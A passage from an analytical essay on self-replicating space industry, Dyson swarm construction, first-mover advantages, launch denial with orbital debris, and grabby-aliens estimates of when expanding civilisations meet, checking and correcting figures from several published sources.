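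Power rises in five-year steps at first and then more smoothly. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Growing from one square kilometre to the complete swarm's area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average.

Most of the 31 years comes from the wait for processing. Without it, a collector would supply enough energy to replace itself in under three days. If processing took one year instead of five, growth would be nearly four times as fast and the whole job would take about ten years. In a forum comment, Stone described the five years as "essentially the doubling time", but 55 doublings of five years each would take 275 years, not 31.

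The timetable starts only once machines that can do all this are on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicating machines and AI sometime in "the next few millennia", a much looser forecast than 31 years and 85 days. Their starting array would weigh about 3,900 tonnes, but they don't count the mines, launchers and factories it would need.

Heat is a bigger problem than the plan allows for. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the plan includes nine times as much energy for processing and losses. If all of that extra energy became heat on the planet during the last four years, each square metre of ground would have to radiate 1.7 billion watts, about 27 times what a square metre of the Sun's surface emits. Nearly all the processing would therefore have to happen off the planet. Even if the launchers wasted only 1% of the lifting energy as heat,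 ground at 1,000 kelvin would take about 130 years to radiate it away. Huge radiators could shorten this, but three decades looks optimistic for dismantling the whole planet.

But a builder wouldn't need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest making collectors from metal film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Iron film that thin weighs 8 grams per square metre, about one five-hundredth of the mass they allow. Stone thinks builders would use asteroids instead of Mercury. The asteroid belt has only about 1/140 of Mercury's mass, so it could supply a complete swarm only if the collectors weighed less than about 60 grams per square metre.

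### Launching probes to other galaxies

Once the swarm was complete, its owners could use it to launch self-replicating probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Fixed launchers with an efficiency of 50% would accelerate the probes, and each probe would carry a rocket for braking. The owners would send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, because dust would destroy most of them at that speed.

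| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies targeted | Time using the swarm's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The six hours in the paper's title is the time for the fusion probes.

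These times depend heavily on the payload being only 30 grams. A detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas had a self-copying payload of 500 tonnes that took 500 years to make a copy. Launching payloads that heavy would take the swarm's entire output for 754 to 11,400 years. That is still short next to a journey of millions of years, but few civilisations would give up all their energy for so long.

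A head start of a few years matters little over the distances between galaxies. If one side launched fusion probes at 80% of light speed and its rival launched antimatter probes at 99% a century later, the rival would reach Andromeda about 600,000 years earlier. To reach other galaxies first, the first side would need either the fastest probes or a way to stop its rival from launching any.

### How long growth would take

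Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who posts as kokotajlod, used a simpler sum to argue that growth could be much faster than in the Mercury plan. Suppose an industry in space starts with a mass of a billion kilograms, or a million tonnes. Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10²³ kg, so the number of doublings needed to match it is

log₂(3.3 × 10²³ / 10⁹) ≈ 48.

At one doubling a month this takes four years, and at one a year it takes 48 years. The last two columns below show how many times larger the first industry would be than a rival that started later with the same seed and grew at the same rate.

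| Doubling time | Time to match Mercury's mass | Lead after a six-month head start | Lead after a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11 months | 67 million times | Mercury is already gone |
| 1 month | 4 years | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 7 months | 28 years | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 year | 48 years | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | 241 years | 1.07 times | 1.15 times |

The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time, because a seed a thousand times smaller would need only ten more doublings. Kokotajlo notes that his calculation ignores limits such as heat, and suggests that builders could avoid the heat limit by mining many cold asteroids.

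Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, offers the best evidence for a particular doubling time. According to AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*, his main result, based on standard data on American industry, is that the economy could double its output about once a year without further breakthroughs if AI and robots did all the work. Labour is the main input that today's factories can't make more of, but they could make robots to do the work. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour paid at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

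Energy sets a limit on how much faster growth could become. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* uses the energy payback time, P, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it. An economy that relies on this source can't grow at a rate above 1/P, so its doubling time is at least

P × ln 2.

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day replaces that energy in ten days. An economy running on such panels could double no faster than once a week. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Binder found that a minimal solar power system built by plentiful robots could double in weeks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

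The yearly figure is the best supported of these, but it describes an economy on Earth, with air, water, roads and millions of existing suppliers. An industry on an asteroid would have none of these, so it would probably start more slowly. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular machines would be to build. It could think of only one public study, Binder's, that made explicit assumptions about AI and used them to estimate how quickly AI could build something of this kind.

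### Stone's three stages of competition

Stone divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of Earth by owning the most powerful AI or the best self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might gain control of the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen, the contest moves to the rest of the Galaxy. Stone guesses the future is about 70% determined in the first stage and 30% in the second, with almost nothing left for the third.

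The last stage matters so little because the owner of a swarm could decide who else gets to leave. Stone imagines one power that sends a ship to Alpha Centauri and another that starts building collectors around the Sun. The ship would take decades or centuries to arrive and then have to build an industry from nothing. Meanwhile, the power that stayed would gain enough energy to launch thousands of faster ships. If the first ship relied on a laser in the Solar System to push it or slow it down, the swarm's owner could block the beam.

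Stone thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. When Kokotajlo asked for a justification of the 20-to-60-year estimate, Stone said it came mostly from an unpublished version of the Mercury model and was a personal opinion. In Stone's version of the race, the first builder has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. If energy doubles every seven months, a fivefold lead corresponds to a head start of about 16 months.

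Stone also estimates that if the first builder spent $500 million on its seed, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, because the first builder's collectors would by then cover about 80 times their original area. After five years of growth, they would cover about 150 times the original area.

A rival that spent only $500 million would stay four years behind. Whether the delay mattered in the end would depend on what was left for the rival to use. If both were mining the same planet, an 80-fold lead would give the first builder about 99% of it. If each had its own half of the material and sunlight, the second would eventually use all of its half too, and the lead would disappear. Agreeing on shares before anyone started could therefore remove much of the advantage of going first. Sunlight would be hard to divide, because collectors closer to the Sun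 can shade those further out. Stone expects this to cause a race towards the Sun, which would stop only when the collectors began to melt or became too expensive to cool.

Even a small part of a swarm would be extremely powerful, though Stone's figure for it is wrong. Stone says that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts. Dividing this by the sunlight that reaches Earth, and then by humanity's energy use, gives

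3.8 × 10²³ / 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.2 million

3.8 × 10²³ / 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 19 billion.

0.1% of a swarm would collect 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 19 billion times the energy people use. If the collectors converted only a third of this into useful power, the ratios would be about 730,000 and 6 billion. None of these ratios is close to 700 million, but the correction doesn't weaken Stone's argument, because aiming less than a millionth of that power at Earth would double the heat the planet absorbs.

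Stone is right that the first 0.1% takes most of the time. Going from 0.1% to a complete swarm is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings out of 55. A builder would therefore look fairly harmless for about four-fifths of the project, then become overwhelmingly strong in the last six years.

### Would anyone get a year's head start?

Kokotajlo agreed that a one-year lead would be decisive, but doubted that anyone would get one. If a country could build self-replicating industry in space, it could probably do so on Earth too, and every power with that technology would be racing to grow. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

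Stone replied that a weaker country might overtake the leaders by moving into space while they were still building up industry on Earth. It might manage this because it already owned mines in space, was willing to invest far more than anyone else, or had rivals who were too busy trying to survive. Stone added that a builder could pass off its first collectors as part of an asteroid mine, but was only 20% confident that anyone could do this, even for a short time.

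Another reader thought the scenario was remote, and compared the gap between today's space-mining research and a self-copying industry in the asteroid belt to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be very hard to hide. This is a good objection to the idea of a secret swarm in the near future, though it is weaker if AIs can do most of the research.

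Nobody would choose to wait, as Kokotajlo argues, but rivals might acquire the technology at different times. If industry doubled every year, a three-month gap would give the leader only a 19% advantage, and the second power could launch its own seed. If industry doubled every month, the same gap would make the leader eight times as large. Launching second would then be a poor alternative to attacking, unless the two had already agreed on shares.

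An attack would also have to come early. Mariner 10, the first spacecraft to visit Mercury, took nearly five months to get there. During a flight that long, an industry that doubled every month would grow 32-fold, while one that doubled every year would grow by a third. A government that feared a fast-growing rival would want to act before launch, while the seed was still within easy reach on Earth.

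A reader called Tom suspected that the contest would be over before anyone reached space. He thought industry on Earth could still grow so much that whoever grew fastest would gain decisive power without leaving. Stone replied that this wasn't clear, but was open to the idea that the second stage doesn't matter much.

Industry can double fewer times on Earth than in space. As calculated earlier, nine doublings of energy use would warm the planet by about 6 degrees, and thirteen would bring energy use up to all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A complete swarm would take another 31 doublings. Suppose two powers start with equal industries, and one doubles every 11 months while the other doubles every 12. The faster one would be only 1.8 times as large after nine years, but 20 times as large after 48. A small, steady advantage is therefore more likely to decide a contest in space than one on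 Earth.

Growth would probably settle the contest on Earth only if the leader grew much faster than its rivals, or grew faster the larger it became. Tom had the second possibility in mind. Control of the most capable AI might also decide the contest by itself. Stone admits that the owner of a swarm run by roughly human-level AI should still fear a superintelligence on Earth.

### Blocking launches with debris

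The first to leave might also try to stop anyone else from following. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines one way to do this. A power could send a self-sufficient outpost into space, then fill low Earth orbit with sand or small metal balls, so that its outpost could grow while everyone else was stuck on the ground.

Let n be the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the area the rocket presents to them, v their speed relative to the rocket and T the time it spends among them. The expected number of collisions is

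E = nσvT,

and the chance of getting through without one is e^(−E). Moorhouse uses an area of 100 square metres and a passage of 500 seconds. With today's debris, he expects one fatal collision in about two million launches. A satellite faces much more danger because it stays in orbit for years, whereas a rocket leaving Earth passes through in minutes.

When E is large, an even chance that at least one launch succeeds requires about e^E × ln 2 launches, a number that grows exponentially with E.

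| Debris in low orbit | Expected collisions per launch | Launches for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| After runaway collisions between satellites, on pessimistic assumptions | 0.25 | 1 |
| 12,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains | 10 | 15,000 |
| 120,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains | 100 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Forethought gives 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes for the last two rows. Moorhouse makes a tenfold error in converting kilograms to tonnes and uses a path through the debris that is five times too short. These errors partly cancel, so the correct figures are about twice his.

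Runaway collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, happen when fragments break up satellites and create more fragments. This could make low orbits very expensive to use, but even on pessimistic assumptions, 78% of rockets leaving Earth would get through the debris.

Deliberately blocking launches with debris is a more serious threat. SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry about 150 tonnes, so 80 launches could deliver 12,000 tonnes of debris. If launch prices fall as Moorhouse expects, those launches would cost less than $1 billion in total by 2040. But these figures hold only if every grain is the ideal size and destroys any rocket it hits. Moorhouse thinks the real amount needed could be 10 to 1,000 times larger.

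Rockets could also carry Whipple shields, which have a thin outer sheet that shatters a fast fragment and a thicker wall behind it that stops the pieces. The wall would have to be about 0.8 cm thick to stop a two-gram fragment at 10 km/s. (Moorhouse gives 0.66 cm because he leaves out the fragment's mass.) Rocket tanks already have walls about half a centimetre thick. If shields stopped 99% of the grains, the expected number of collisions in the worst case would fall from 100 to one, and 37% of rockets would get through. Shields are a far better defence than sending more rockets, because the number of unshielded launches needed rises exponentially with the expected number of collisions, while the amount of debris the attacker has to add rises only in proportion to it.

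If the shield failed to shatter the fragments, a rocket the size of a Falcon 9 would need about 75 tonnes of solid aluminium, more than twice its empty weight. Larger rockets would need less shielding for their size, because they have less surface area relative to their volume.

An attacker would struggle to put enough debris in orbit before others stopped it. Launch sites are easy to find and bomb, and rivals could launch outposts of their own in the meantime. The smallest fragments fall back to Earth within days or months, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them. Debris from the Moon takes less energy to launch but would have to slow down near Earth. Braking in the upper atmosphere would take three to six months to bring it into a low orbit, and loose sand would mostly miss or burn up.

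Moorhouse therefore ended up less worried than he began, and thinks rockets would more likely than not get through eventually. This makes debris a weak reason to think the first to leave would win. But a power that controlled the space around Earth could have other ways to keep rivals on the ground. Moorhouse's conclusion doesn't cover interceptors or lasers in orbit, or sabotage of launch sites, any of which might work better than debris. A reader argued that satellites would have a natural advantage over rockets, which are large, fragile and slow as they leave the atmosphere.

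### Industry in space in late 2026

Companies are putting AI computers into orbit, but so far only as experiments. Google launched a test satellite on 1 October for a year of trials (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that the satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and answers simple requests to the company's Gemini model. The same rocket carried a satellite from the start-up Cowboy Space, which is testing a laser that sends solar power to Earth.

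SpaceX has much larger plans. In late November, the US Federal Communications Commission gave it permission to put a million computing satellites into low orbit. The first should go up in 2027, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, wants 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year, while the company's record is 165 orbital launches in a year. The satellites will carry a computer that links 72 AI chips and weighs about half a tonne, according to *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (Mediasat, 2026). Nvidia announced it on 1 December and says that some of the products are still in development.

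Competition with people for land and power is already giving companies a reason to move some industry off Earth. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that voters in ten American states backed limits on data centres in November, and that satellite executives say this strengthens the case for computing in orbit. But computing in orbit is still far more expensive than on Earth, and each megawatt needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator.

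Industry that can copy itself is much further off. Start-ups such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, but the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions together brought back less than 150 grams of asteroid material. Factories on Earth still make the chips, panels and radiators for every satellite.

An analyst quoted by Mediasat forecasts that SpaceX could have 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in orbit by 2028, more than the 3 gigawatts that Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan starts with. But the Mercury plan would use its power to run machines that make more collectors. SpaceX's satellites would run AI models and depend on rockets from Earth for every replacement.

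## How long expanding civilisations take to meet

The first powers to build self-copying industry in space will probably start on the same planet. Civilisations that begin around distant stars would have no contact at first and could expand for a very long time before they met.

"Meeting" can mean three different events. First contact happens when a signal, probe or weapon from one civilisation reaches the other. The border closes when no unclaimed space is left between them. Total contact happens when the border has closed and each side can reach every region the other holds.

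Suppose two civilisations start at the same time near the middle of the Galaxy, 10,000 light-years apart, and both expand at 10% of light speed. First contact comes after 10,000 years, when each could see the other's earliest large structures. Their frontiers touch halfway between their homes after 50,000 years. The frontiers have further to travel to meet elsewhere, so the border between them takes about 500,000 years to reach the Galaxy's edge. The civilisations are then in total contact, because a fleet from either side could eventually reach any star the other held.

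The size of the universe can delay a meeting between civilisations that start far apart, perhaps by a billion years. AIs and humans on Earth would be in full contact from the first day, and at most one or both of them would have somewhere else to go.

### The grabby aliens model

The best-known estimate for civilisations born far apart comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose model of wasteful races for empty space appeared earlier. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, describe "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control and never die out unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. The chance that one has appeared in a given small region by time t after the Big Bang is

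(t/k)ⁿ,

unless another has already claimed the region. The model's three parameters are the power n, the timescale k and the speed of expansion.

The power n is the number of "hard steps" in evolution, which are steps that would each take far longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one hard step within a time T is nearly proportional to T, so the chance of completing n in a row is nearly proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is about 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

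On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen in time, the gaps between them should be roughly equal, and the time left after the last step should be about as long as each gap. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion left for complex life, which suggests 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about four hard steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of the planet becoming habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 steps as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

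"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates k, the overall rate at which grabby civilisations appear, by assuming that today is a typical date for one to start. This gives k to within about a factor of two. Today's date is informative even if humans never become grabby.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half of light speed, because astronomers have seen no sign of them. In their model, grabby civilisations already control a third to a half of the universe by the time a typical one starts, and most of those visible from Earth would look larger than the full Moon. If they expanded slowly, it would be surprising not to see any. A frontier that set out from a billion light-years away at half of light speed would be visible from Earth for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed, it would be visible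 for only 110 million years, so few civilisations would happen to look at the right time.

They then simulate when the frontiers would meet. If a rival's frontier would reach Earth in two billion years, and humans set out towards it today at the same speed, the two would meet halfway in about one billion years.

| Chance that Earth's descendants have met another grabby civilisation | n = 6, half of light speed | n = 12, three-quarters of light speed |
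|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

The headline estimate of 200 million to 2 billion years covers roughly the middle half of both cases. Durham University's *scientists model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives a single figure of about a billion years. The difference between the columns comes from n. In the model, slower expansion would place civilisations closer together but would not change when they meet, because the assumption about today's date fixes the timing.

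Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the model's galaxy density, these would fill a sphere with a radius of 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. Even the larger sphere is less than a thousandth of the reachable universe. If the model is right, a civilisation from Earth could claim far fewer than Ord's 20 billion galaxies, because others would get to most of them first.

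A civilisation that delays its expansion would also lose more territory if it had rivals than if the expansion of space were its only limit, but the loss would still be small. If civilisations spread at half the speed of light, each year of delay moves the eventual border a quarter of a light-year towards the late starter. This would reduce its final territory by between one part in 300 million and one part in 2 billion, compared with one part in 5 billion from the expansion of space alone. A ten-year war on Earth would therefore reduce the winner's final territory by less than one part in 10 million.

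The simulations predict when civilisations meet but not whether they fight. Hanson and colleagues say that civilisations might go to war over territory or keep a peaceful border, and they assume peace only when calculating final sizes. Their model requires more than 10,000 quiet civilisations per grabby one for even one other civilisation ever to have existed in the Galaxy. If the ratio is lower, any war in the Galaxy during the next several million years will probably be between powers that came from Earth.

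### Doubts about the model

Much of the argument for grabby aliens is that they would explain why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If intelligent life must pass through several unlikely evolutionary steps, nearly all civilisations should otherwise arise on long-lived planets in the distant future. But if expanding civilisations are filling the universe, new ones can evolve only in space that hasn't yet been taken, so they have to appear early.

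Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge the first stage of this argument. They accept that five popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to the origin of our species, are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart. But they propose that some of these steps could happen only after conditions on Earth's surface had changed. The timing may therefore reflect those changes rather than a series of lucky accidents. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but if they are right, the power law and the table above lose their justification. In Hanson's simulations, a smaller n means a longer wait before civilisations meet.

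Tristan Cook, who rebuilt and extended the model, objected that our living on a planet only about 4.5 billion years old is itself evidence that hard steps are few or that long-lived planets are rarely suitable for life. Either would explain our early arrival without any aliens. Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this restates his own point that anyone who rejects the deadline has to accept one of those two alternatives. The reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. Hanson also reports that one of Cook's calculations, which allowed for longer-lived planets, gave a 60% chance of less than one grabby civilisation in a volume the size of the observable universe, in which case a meeting might never happen.

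Another weakness of the speed estimate is that it relies on expansion being easy to see, as Ivliev points out. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes civilisations make might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, and that expansion could then be slower. Slower expansion would affect the size of each civilisation's territory much more than when they meet. At 10% of light speed, each would fill only 1/125 of the volume it would fill at 50%, but their frontiers would touch at about the same date.

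*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds that a mostly full universe with an empty region around Earth is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that our part of the universe is much like any other. The usual answer is that observers like us could have evolved only in an empty region, so finding ourselves in one isn't a coincidence.

The most useful revision is Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, wanted a model that would survive if the hard steps didn't. He gives every galaxy the same constant chance, λ, of producing an expander in each billion years after some starting date. If space were not expanding, the fraction filled after a time T would be very nearly

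1 − e^(−X), where X = πNλu³T⁴/3.

N is the number of galaxies per unit volume and u is the speed at which civilisations expand. Time appears to the fourth power because the volume of each territory grows with the cube of its age while new territories keep appearing. Kipping's full calculation also includes cosmic expansion, which slows the filling. At 10% of light speed, half the universe would be full today if one galaxy in a million had produced an expander since the universe was 4.5 billion years old. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many expanders would take the universe from half full to 99.9% full, so it would go from mostly empty to mostly full fairly quickly.

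Kipping runs his model only up to the present and warns against extending it into the far future, when few new stars will form. But for the next few billion years, his formula is a useful check on Hanson's. If expanding civilisations fill half the universe today, they will overrun half of the remaining galaxies in a little under three billion years. A civilisation that left now at the same speed would have an even chance of meeting another frontier within about 1.3 billion years. If the universe is only 10% full, the wait is around five billion years. If it is 1% full, roughly three-quarters of the untouched galaxies will never be overrun.

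The first of these figures falls within Hanson's range, although Kipping's model has no hard steps. "About a billion years" is therefore a reasonable estimate for anyone who already believes that much of the universe is occupied. The evidence for that belief is thin. Kipping shows that one common way of reasoning about our own existence favours a universe about 63% full, while another gives almost no information about how full it is.

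### Borders between distant territories

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out where the border between two civilisations would lie. If they start at the same time and expand equally fast, the border is a flat plane halfway between their homes. If one starts earlier, the border is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer. Every point on it is further from the first civilisation's home than from the second's by the distance the first had covered when the second began.

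Olson expects these borders to be thin. Self-replicating probes could fill a galaxy faster than they could travel to the next one, so two civilisations would rarely arrive in the same galaxy before one of them had filled it. He also checked whether expansion, which has to hop from galaxy to galaxy, would spread as evenly as in the geometric model. In a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no hop longer than 60 million light-years, the shortest routes were only about 1% longer than straight lines.

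Olson's main example is a civilisation that is about to expand when it sees another, three billion light-years away, just beginning to do so. The light took three billion years to arrive, and the other civilisation has been expanding since it left. If its frontier moves at 99% of light speed, it is now only 30 million light-years from the observer. Olson's formula gives the following results.

| Speed of both civilisations, as a share of light speed | Share of its possible territory that the observer still gets | Observer's share of the whole reachable universe |
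|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 27% | 5.9% |
| 75% | 16% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 6% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A higher top speed helps the observer up to about 75% of light speed. Beyond that, it helps the rival more, because the rival started earlier. An observer that sees two rivals is much worse off. If both are three billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, an observer whose top speed is above about 76% of light speed will eventually run into one of them in every direction. Olson calls such a civilisation "trapped", because it would have no unclaimed space left to move into, however large the universe was.

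Because space is expanding, civilisations that start far enough apart will never meet. Olson puts the limit of the reachable universe at 16.7 billion light-years, close to Ord's 16.5 billion. Two civilisations that leave today at half the speed of light can each travel half that distance, so they can meet only if their homes are within 16.7 billion light-years of each other. At a tenth of the speed of light, the maximum separation falls to 3.3 billion light-years.

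Civilisations that meet have a limited time in which they could fight over all their territory. Suppose one holds a territory three billion light-years across, about the largest in Hanson's estimate. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light could get from the border to the far side only if it left within about the next 17 billion years.

Neighbouring expansionist civilisations are probably far away. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2018) covers 81 combinations of speed, arrival date and conditions for life. In nearly all of them, the closest visible civilisation that had taken over a galaxy was at least 250 million light-years away. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives distances of around a billion light-years for territories that span many galaxies.

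### Two fleets from Earth

These distances would not separate two civilisations that leave the same planet. In Olson's geometry they would start from the same point, so no surface would lie halfway between their homes. They would have to agree on a border, perhaps by taking half the sky each, or race for every star. The second to leave can win a race if it is slightly faster.

Suppose the first fleet leaves at speed v₁, and the second leaves T years later at a higher speed, v₂. After t years, the first has travelled v₁t and the second v₂(t − T). The second catches up when the two are equal, which happens at

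t = v₂T / (v₂ − v₁).

Multiplying by v₁ gives the distance from Earth:

d = v₁v₂T / (v₂ − v₁).

If the first fleet leaves ten years earlier at 0.50 of light speed and the second travels at 0.51, the second catches up at a distance d of 0.50 × 0.51 × 10 / 0.01, or 255 light-years. This happens 510 years after the first fleet left.

| First fleet's speed | Second fleet's speed | Overtaken after a 1-year head start | Overtaken after a 10-year head start | Overtaken after a 100-year head start |
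|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 26 light-years | 255 light-years | 2,550 light-years |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 3 light-years | 30 light-years | 300 light-years |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 light-year | 10 light-years | 101 light-years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 110 light-years | 1,100 light-years | 11,000 light-years |

A civilisation that leaves first at half of light speed therefore gets few of the Galaxy's stars. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) gives the density of stars near the Sun as 0.14 per cubic parsec, so a sphere with a radius of 255 light-years holds about 280,000 stars. The faster second fleet would reach all the other stars in the Galaxy first. A head start helps more when the first fleet travels near light speed, because a rival can't go much faster.

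A civilisation's rate of expansion can depend as much on how quickly it builds ships as on how fast they travel. If ships travel at 10% of light speed between stars five light-years apart, and settlers at each star need 50 years to build the next ships, the frontier advances at only 5% of light speed. A rival with identical ships that builds in 45 years gains five years at every stop and makes up a ten-year head start in two stops.

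The formula also shows why an expansion would be hard to call back. If v₁ and v₂ are equal, the denominator is zero and the pursuer never catches up. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, uses this point against the idea that mutant probes would hold back an expansion by preying on the others. The predators would also have to stop and copy themselves, and even a fast group couldn't chase a frontier that was moving away in every direction. A government that changed its mind ten years after a launch would likewise need faster ships to stop the fleet, although a laser beam or radio message sent then would catch a fleet travelling at half the speed of light ten light-years from the launch point.

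The faster fleet can overtake the slower one without a battle and settle stars further out. But the slower civilisation will then be surrounded, able to grow only by using its own stars better or taking someone else's. That gives the civilisation that leaves first another reason to attack its rival before the rival launches.

### Why unclaimed space is a temporary outlet

Civilisations that avoid each other at first will still run short of new territory if they keep growing, and sooner than the size of the Galaxy suggests. A frontier that moves outward at a constant speed v encloses a volume

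V = (4/3)π(vt)³

after t years. The volume gained each year, as a share of the volume already held, is

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t.

Faster ships make the territory larger but don't raise its percentage growth rate, because speed cancels out of the calculation. Settled space grows by 3% a year after a century, 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Once settlement spans the thickness of the Galaxy's disc, about a thousand light-years, it can spread only sideways and the rate falls from 3/t to 2/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began.

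After 300 years, an economy that grows by 1% a year therefore starts to grow faster than the volume it has settled. Over the following 700 years, the settled volume increases 37-fold, while the economy would have to increase about 1,060-fold to sustain that rate. Each unit of economic activity would then have about one twenty-ninth as much space and starlight.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra report that Sebastian von Hoerner calculated in 1975 that a population growing by 2% a year would have to expand at light speed once its frontier was about 50 parsecs (160 light-years) from home. They update this distance to between 70 and 100 parsecs because population growth has slowed. Wiley describes a similar calculation by Colin McInnes, who called the limit a "light cage" and put it at 300 light-years for growth of 1% a year. If the frontier expands at only 5% of light speed, the limit falls to 15 light-years,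 a region with about 52 stars.

Dyson swarms would give the first settlers plenty of energy, but steady growth would soon use up even a star's output. According to Mullan and Haqq-Misra, energy use that kept growing at 2.6% a year would match the Sun's entire output by 3140 and that of a whole galaxy by 4030. Growth would have to slow before that second date, because no ship that left today could be much more than 2,000 light-years away by then, which would put most of the galaxy's stars out of reach.

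Faster growth brings the limit closer. At one doubling a year, Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, industry would be using the Sun's full output after 44 years. New territory alone could sustain that pace only during the first 4.3 years of expansion, which is about how long light takes to reach the nearest star. The AIs with the most to gain from leaving Earth would therefore be the first to need resources faster than expansion into empty space could supply them.

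*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) argues that no civilisation can sustain exponential expansion, so any that try will either slow down or collapse, which might explain why nobody has seen them. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that this treats an interstellar civilisation as a single economy. Early humans spread across the world as separate tribes, and the species kept spreading whether or not each tribe used its resources sustainably. Similarly, a shortage around one star needn't stop settlers at another from launching more ships.

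Wiley makes the related point that growth can continue at the frontier while levelling off behind it. McInnes himself showed that a civilisation which managed this could fill the Galaxy in a few million years. This is a good answer to the prediction of collapse, but it leaves the people behind the frontier surrounded by settled neighbours, with no new territory. When the frontier is 50 light-years out, about half of the settled volume lies within ten light-years of it. That share falls to 19% at 150 light-years and 3% at 1,000.

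Earth would be at the centre of the settled region, further from unclaimed space than any other settled world, and that distance would grow each year. Those who stayed could stop growing, use their resources more efficiently, trade, or take from their neighbours. A defender's advantage might make the last option unattractive, but they would still face it within centuries or a few thousand years, long before Earth's descendants were likely to meet anyone from another galaxy.

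Spreading outward most reliably provides enough room for civilisations that need little of it. After 10,000 years of expansion, the frontier adds only 0.03% a year to a civilisation's territory. A civilisation that insists on growing 1% a year will have run out of room thousands of years earlier, and one content with 0.03% could probably manage with no growth at all.

### How long an attack would take

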